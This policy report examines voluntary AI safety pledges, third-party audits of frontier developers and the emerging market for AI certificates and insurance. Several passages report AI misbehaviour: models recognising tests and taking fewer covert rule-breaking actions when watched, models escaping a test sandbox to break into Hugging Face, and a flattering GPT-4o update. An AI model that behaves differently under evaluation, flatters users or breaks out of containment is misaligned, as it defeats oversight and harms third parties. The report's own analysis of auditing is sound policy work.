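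A company may change or drop its policy before a buyer's long contract ends. Potoski and Prakash noted that a company can change its own policy more easily than a club's rules, which is one reason for a joint scheme whose rules no single member controls.

### Federal testing with unpublished rules

The US government then introduced its own voluntary scheme. President Trump planned to sign an order on AI in front of industry executives on 21 May 2026, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House said the order created a process for frontier developers to voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models with the government.

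Anthony Aguirre welcomed the order in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) as a step in the right direction, but thought that voluntary frameworks were not enough. Officials reportedly finished working out the details in early August and declined to publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only and amounts to a licensing system. A company that hopes to sell to the government, or wants its goodwill on other matters, may indeed find it hard to refuse.

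On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they praise the attempt to make AI safe but object to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models.

Secret testing may still be useful, because government testers can know things about weapons or foreign hackers that they cannot share with a private auditor, and a developer may fix a flaw they find. But a test with unpublished rules does little to support a market in certificates. If a developer tells a bank that it took part in such a test, the bank cannot know what the testers looked for, how long they had, or whether a bad result would have changed anything.

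### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the 2023 pledges but did not sign the accord.

The companies were under pressure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test got into systems they should not have reached. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a poll that month in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It also quotes Trump's description of the accord as "almost like a constitution, in a way".

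The accord is much shorter than the 2023 pledges and contains four "layers of controls and audits". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the layers at length. The layers had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force and the White House announced those in the right-hand column.

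| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December |
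| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the rest | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In October the task force set up a working group on the accord and told companies to report incidents promptly. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

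The December dates improve on the September text. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin points out that the companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the Treasury, says a government lawyer would immediately strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The September text used "will" only once, about the meetings. By December the companies had agreed to hire an auditor and, in the White House's words, "committed to having in place minimum internal standards".

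### What the accord leaves open

The companies still decide who counts as an independent auditor. They might accept a large accounting firm, a specialist laboratory, a two-person consultancy, or even a firm that earns most of its income from the developer it audits.

The companies also decide what the auditor examines. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its monitoring to cover one-tenth of what its models do, and it does, the control passes. The audits of Responsible Care had the same weakness. In December the White House instead described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which could mean much more or just be loose wording.

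The order of the deadlines makes this worse, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the controls. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an audit measures something against requirements that already exist. An auditor hired in December, before there is a standard, may help write one in January and would later be judging its own work.

The findings go to the board committee, and the companies have not promised to publish them. A customer or insurer may therefore learn that an audit took place but not what the auditor found. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes, and there is no minimum number of audits.

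The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". American consumer law can be used against a company that deceives its customers, as it was against TRUSTe, but a statement about what companies "should" do is a poor basis for such a case.

### For and against the accord

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He considers it in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

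There is a serious case for starting with voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues, who are skeptical of unchecked pledges, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, focus on more than legal risk, and use the same approach in several countries. Trump made a cruder version of the argument when he said that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. A law written today might also require a test that becomes useless within a year.

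The accord may also make it easier for competitors to work together. Competitors that agree on common standards risk violating antitrust law, which forbids collusion. Martin thinks the president's signature could be read as a hint that the government would not object to cooperation on safety, although the accord does not say so.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, welcomes the call for outside assessment but objects that it comes without rules for the assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of vastly different rigour, and that customers might mistake a favourable but narrow report for approval of the whole system. Desai gives the example of a firm reviewing controls it helped to design. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent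 review of the auditors' work.

Schellman sells AI assessments, so it would gain from rules that require accredited assessors and keep cheaper competitors out. This calls for more caution about the remedies than about the diagnosis, since the gaps are visible in the text. Desai also warns against a process so expensive that smaller developers cannot take part.

Martin objects that a company has no business reason to move money from improving models' capabilities to safety work unless it would earn at least as much there, and that the accord does not change either return. This financial pressure is strong in companies that are still losing money, such as Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin would judge any agreement by whether it is effective, verifiable and enforceable, the tests that applied to the Treasury's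 own deals.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the voluntary approach. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

Londoño and Pascal disagree mainly about whether a company's own interests will make it keep the promise. The record of other industries suggests that this depends on the danger. Companies have good reasons of their own to stop a model from hacking their partners or leaking their customers' data, and the accord might help them do it better. They have much weaker reasons to spend money on protecting strangers from misuse, and Pascal's argument is more convincing there.

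The politics of the accord also fit the theory that companies make pledges to prevent legislation. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress is deadlocked. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies that face only a weak threat of legislation can satisfy the public with a small promise. The soft wording of September fits that model, but six rival companies that had to agree on a text quickly might have chosen similar wording without trying to prevent a law.

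### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, some of the same companies signed another pledge in France. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier AI alone. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

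Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, stayed out of the Paris Call, while Microsoft did the reverse. With so many pledges available, a company can sign only the ones that suit it and still tell customers that it has signed an international or presidential commitment on AI safety. Customers would have to compare the texts to know what the company has committed to.

### Two pledges in an auditor's hands

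One of the 2023 pledges was to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. Suppose a company hires an auditor to check whether it kept this pledge, and gives the auditor access to its staff lists, budgets and minutes.

The auditor finds that the team has grown from 40 people to 60 since 2023, but its share of the staff has fallen from 4 per cent to 2 because the company has grown from 1,000 people to 3,000. The team asked to delay two product launches and got one delay. It received about half the computing power it requested. These facts are solid, but the auditor still cannot say whether the company kept its word. The one delay might show that managers listen to the team, or that they listen only half the time. A company that chooses and pays the auditor will prefer the kinder reading, and the pledge gives the auditor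 no grounds to insist on the harsher one.

Wang and colleagues could score this promise only by asking whether a company had published evidence of empowering its teams. A company could make the promise checkable by adding that the head of the safety team can stop any release, that only the board can overrule that decision, and that the company will publish how often each has happened. An auditor could compare the published numbers with the minutes.

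The promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 looks far better because it needs no interpretation. On 1 January 2027, anyone who can see the contract will know whether the company has signed one, and a company that has not will find it hard to pretend otherwise.

But the promise is precise only about the date. A contract for two days of reading policy documents would meet the deadline as well as one for six months inside the company with full access to its models. A second auditor could add up what the developer pays the first one, but would have no agreed figure above which the first no longer counts as independent. The company could also keep its promise on 31 December and dismiss the auditor in February.

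A more useful promise would specify the work as well as the hiring. For example, the company could promise that by 31 March 2027 a firm earning less than a tenth of its income from the company will repeat the network break-in test on the latest model, with its refusals removed, and publish the scores next to the company's own. An auditor could check the date, the income, the model and the scores. The promise would still not oblige the company to act, even if both sets of scores showed that the model broke in every time.

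## What an outside audit of AI safety testing can establish

If an outside firm repeats a developer's network break-in test and gets the same score, the public learns that the developer reported the score honestly. How much more the public learns depends on what else the firm saw. The firm may have tested the model that customers use, or a more cautious version prepared for the visit. The developer may also have a stronger model that only its own staff can use.

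### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much checking supports an auditor's conclusion. Financial auditors make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. A high level means the auditor is very sure of the conclusion, which could be that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it could still miss |
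|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
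| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, with continuous monitoring; any decision or document the auditor asks for | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little | Entirely new ways to cheat |

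An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries wouldn't call such a short examination an audit. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the company followed its rules for releasing a model. It also checks that the model it tested is the one customers get. These checks should catch companies that are careless or that report only their best results.

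At AAL-3, the computing records are complete enough to reveal any large training run the company has not mentioned, and someone other than the company must pay the auditor. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary for verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the best current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027, but only after large investments.

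Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or certify products, including METR and UL Solutions, and would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend. There is less reason to doubt their lists of what each level would miss, because those lists do little to increase demand.

### Practice since January 2026

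Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own, and agreed that the risk was low.

Evaluators have since been given more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

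Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to the way bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes these terms.

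The arrangement goes beyond AAL-1 and includes some of the continuous presence that AAL-3 requires. But AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. Even AAL-2 requires an accredited auditor, and no body yet accredits auditors of frontier AI.

### Limits of the tests themselves

More access does not solve every problem, because the tests have limits of their own.

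A model may behave well because it recognises that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware they were being tested. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the same worry about the company's tests. An auditor who repeated those tests exactly would face the same problem.

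Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a failed break-in may only mean that the testers were not skilful enough. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents solved only about 20 per cent of 1,507 tasks based on known software flaws, yet found 34 previously unknown flaws in the same run. In an earlier experiment, an agent exploited 87 per cent of a small set of flaws when researchers gave it a description of each one, and 7 per cent when they did not. Someone who saw only the lower figure would have badly underestimated the agent.

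Testers can also easily miss rare failures. A tester might make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard, which is as many as a popular chatbot could get in an afternoon. If the safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts, the tester has about a three in four chance of seeing no failure.

Companies sometimes use evidence other than tests to support a claim that a model lacks an ability. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

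A third difficulty is that an update can make a sound result out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it had made the model flatter users excessively. The company's pre-release tests had not caught this. A company can also change a system's behaviour without updating the model, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool.

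Mayoral-Vilches argues that a security certificate can lapse even if the product never changes, because attackers' methods improve. The paper concerns European rules for digital products, not frontier models. It cites an estimate that the median time from publication of a software flaw to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that develops AI security tools, which stands to gain from the paper's proposed remedy of continuous, AI-run security. An AI certificate could still lapse in a similar way, since a new way to get around a model's refusals may work on a model that passed its tests a month earlier.

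Brundage and colleagues would check more often what changes more quickly, with a deep review of a company's management once or twice a year, extra reviews after new releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change daily. An audit's conclusion would expire once its assumptions no longer held.

Finally, the riskiest system may not be the one on sale. Companies also have experimental models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who correctly finds that the public chatbot is well protected can still be wrong about the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". If thieves copy a model from a poorly guarded internal server, they can run it without the filters that an auditor approved. METR examined internal risk in its report on the four companies, assessing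 whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside the company that built them.

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but someone at the company still has to decide to delay its release. To learn whether that happens, an auditor has to read meeting minutes and interview staff.

### METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026

METR's most detailed published work on a single company is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This is a safety question because if AI speeds up the development of new models, everyone has less time to test each one.

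The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

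*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had better access than it had expected, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself. The interviews and the length of the work would fit AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor would also have tested the systems and repeated some of the company's measurements.

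Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published estimates vary a good deal:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined score from many benchmarks, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
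| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because a quick experiment may still have to wait for computing power or lead nowhere.

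METR warns at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

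Earlier redactions had mattered less. In October 2025, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to its sabotage report were justified on balance. Sato, of METR, wrote that redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions. The most informative evidence is often what a company least wants its competitors to see, so deeper access can leave the public with less to check.

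When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026 to give it the full report or the missing information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify. Brundage and colleagues suggest that in some cases a regulator could receive the full report while the public gets a summary, which would at least give readers a second opinion on the hidden evidence.

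### What METR found in the August risk report

Anthropic had published its own account of the speed-up in August, writing that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a less definite private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

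Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for research that AI has accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

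Readers can be confident that an outside team spent eleven weeks inside the company and found clear signs of faster progress, and that the company broadly agrees. They also know that the public version of the August report sounded more certain than the private one, which outsiders would probably not have learned without METR. Finally, they know that important evidence is missing, and roughly what kind.

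Readers cannot recalculate the overall estimate or judge for themselves whether 1.3 is more likely than 3. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations. METR in turn had to trust that Anthropic's records were complete. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, but readers can apply that rule only if the auditor tells them what the company refused.

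### Standards, accreditation and people

METR could choose its own methods because it was answering a research question, but a certifier needs a standard that defines a pass. Brundage and colleagues found that standards for outside assessment were at an early stage, and that evaluators mostly worked under confidential contracts written for each job. Commercial certification standards such as AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, do not settle what a frontier developer's own safety testing should have to show.

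No one formally oversees the auditors, either. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Part of their case is that accounting firms failed in their audits of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company. They also warn about auditors depending on a few large clients, which an auditor of frontier AI could hardly avoid.

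Accreditation could also cover an auditor's own security, since anyone who wants a developer's secrets may find the auditor easier to attack than the developer. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

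Qualified auditors may remain scarce even after the rules for audits are written. An auditor of a whole company needs experts in AI testing, computer security, management and perhaps biology. Many people with this experience have worked for the developers or may want to, so Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The companies that signed the White House accord must hire from this small field by the end of December.

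### Whether partial audits help or mislead

Partial audits have already found important errors. METR caught the miscounted survey answer and the difference between the two versions of the August report. It expected Anthropic to revise its February report after the review, so the review probably improved the document. Brundage and colleagues add that government testers in Britain and the United States have found flaws that developers fixed before release. Evaluators also learn by doing partial audits. A company that insisted on waiting for AAL-3 could avoid outside scrutiny for years.

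The argument against partial audits is that readers may mistake a narrow finding for general approval, as Desai argued about the accord. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud. Some AI audits would not catch even a simple deception. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

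Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends largely on what the reader is told. A dated report that gives the audit's scope, its level of assurance and what the company withheld is useful even if the audit was modest. A pass mark based on the same work omits these details, which a careful buyer would need. The current evidence supports such reports but not a general certificate of safety. A customer who hears only that METR assessed Anthropic could easily assume that METR approved Claude's safeguards, although the November assessment was about the speed of research.

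## Who asks for AI certificates: customers, insurers, investors and the public sector

The people who would benefit from a careful audit of a frontier developer will not necessarily pay for one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59 per cent of Americans, and 55 per cent of the AI experts surveyed, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This distrust supports a market in certificates only if it changes what somebody buys, insures or funds.

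Much of the published evidence about these buyers comes from firms that sell audits, insurance or compliance software. These firms know the market, but they have a reason to describe demand as strong. Evidence of what companies actually buy or require is better, but there is less of it.

### What is on sale in 2026

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, cover how an organisation manages its AI. A certifier checks, for example, whether the organisation has made someone responsible for each system and whether it assesses risks and corrects problems. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited the first of these certifiers in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB approved the following May.

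A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers. The British standards body BSI warns in National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers* that qualified auditors are scarce. It also says that "hundreds" of British firms offer AI assurance, and that AI developers provide many of these services. BSI sells certification too, so it would gain if buyers avoided less formal competitors.

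Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025. But the standard doesn't require a network break-in test or specify a result at which a company must delay a release. Similarly, Responsible Care's audits set no limits on emissions.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten tools for governing AI, from laws to labels, on their value as market signals. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 and five others "none", and only the Swiss Digital Trust Label "strong". The ratings are their own judgement, and they argue for a new kind of certificate. "None" seems too low for ISO/IEC 42001, since companies advertise their certificates, presumably because some buyers care.

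AIUC-1 is narrower and more technical. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers or changing code. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, lists 51 requirements, with 65 compulsory controls and 65 optional ones. Fin, which sells a certified agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate takes four to ten weeks to obtain and lasts 12 months, and that AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

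The accounting firm KPMG has a certificate for one of its own AI agents and lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. These companies mostly sell products built on AI models and do not develop frontier models.

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses the auditor. AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the accompanying insurance. No outside body vouches for the whole arrangement in the way an accreditation body vouches for an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier.

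AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would directly cost the company money. The history of Underwriters Laboratories and its fire insurers supports their argument. But the incentive is only as strong as AIUC's own share of each loss, and it applies only to losses that its policies cover.

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the SOC 2 criteria, joined AIUC to offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification. The partners call this the first comprehensive, independent review of the "business risk" of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Desai, whose firm Schellman was the first auditor that AIUC accredited, considers the pairing promising but warns that better methods alone cannot guarantee credible results. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and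 taking comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 with AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The company's system for managing AI | An agent that the vendor selects | The supplier's data safeguards and the agent |
| Some holders | Anthropic, Fieldguide | ElevenLabs, KPMG, Fin, Harvey, Cursor, Lovable, BlackLine | Fieldguide held both before the joint offer |
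| Cost | Depends on the company's size | Depends on scope; four to ten weeks' work | Depends on scope |
| A frontier model's dangerous capabilities | No set tests or limits | Tests of the agent, not of the model's full ability | The same as AIUC-1 |

The last row follows from what AIUC-1 tests. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually can't remove the model's refusals in order to measure its full ability, and the company's customers want to know how the finished product behaves anyway.

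Several early holders of the AIUC-1 certificate are close to the audit business. Fieldguide sells a platform for auditors that supports AIUC-1 audits (Fieldguide, 2026). BlackLine makes accounting software and says it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to get the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Their decisions to get certified may be weak evidence of demand among ordinary companies.

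### What customers ask for

Oliver Nixon, who researches venture capital, writes in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that large companies' purchasing rules are turning responsible AI "from a nice-to-have into a sales requirement". Nixon doesn't say how many companies have such rules, or how many of the rules require a certificate. KPMG reports that more than 250 security leaders from large American companies belong to a consortium that helps shape AIUC-1. These leaders approve suppliers, so their interest matters, but joining a consortium commits a company to much less than refusing to buy from uncertified vendors would.

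Zeltser is more cautious, writing that the clearest reason to get AIUC-1 "would be buyers asking for it". Even if buyers don't ask, the certificate can help a vendor lead the conversation about security.

AIUC-1's controls suggest what buyers worry about. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, from a compliance consultancy, lists plans for harmful outputs that injure customers and for invented answers that cost them money. A vendor must also check its model provider's data handling, privacy controls and security. Through these checks, demand could reach frontier developers, much as SOC 2 spread along supply chains. Developers would then have a commercial reason to prove that they protect data, but perhaps no new reason to prove that their models can't help someone attack a hospital.

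Papakonstantinou and colleagues add another reason why customers may see little evidence unless they insist on it. A developer that publishes its system's weaknesses gives competitors, regulators and people who might sue a guide to them, while a competitor that publishes little avoids this exposure. In court, a risk that a company wrote down and did not fix can do more damage than one it never acknowledged. A certificate could let a developer give customers some proof without publishing every weakness, although a lawsuit might still make the auditor's working papers public.

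### After the Hugging Face break-in

Customers had reason to ask about safety testing in July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using a previously unknown flaw. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days.

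Perrigo describes how the industry reacted with a campaign for open models, which anyone can download and run. Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the government not to ban models with downloadable weights. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Google added their names later.

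PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) suggests that banks drew a similar conclusion, but a headline about banks' preferences is weak evidence that any bank cancelled a contract. Researchers would need data on renewals and spending from before and after July to measure whether clients left OpenAI. Even those figures would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI released stronger models in the following months, and its sales could have grown while some clients left over the break-in.

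A move to open models would not necessarily signal demand for safety testing. A bank that runs a model on its own computers is less exposed to an accident at OpenAI. But people outside the bank may be no safer, since users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards and the developer can hardly recall the model once people have downloaded it.

The certificates on sale would not have answered a customer's main question either. The models that broke out were in an internal test, whereas an AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent that a vendor has chosen to submit for examination. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might have asked whether OpenAI had rules for such tests, but could have passed the company without trying to break out of the test environment.

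### Insurers: exclusions and new cover

A business's general liability policy pays when the business injures someone, damages their property or causes them certain other harms, such as libel. Many of these policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (a different ISO from the standards body) gave insurers three optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest excludes all three kinds of harm, another excludes only harms such as libel, and the third excludes injuries and damage from products and finished work.

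The definition of generative AI is broad and covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", an association of insurance agents. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

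Hinton (2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton interviewed, warns that an insurer may file an exclusion without using it, so the count doesn't measure how many insurers use the exclusions or what share of customers has lost cover. A Verisk executive who helped write the clauses did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026). Insurance News reports that, according to the broker Gallagher, the clauses have started to appear in policies.

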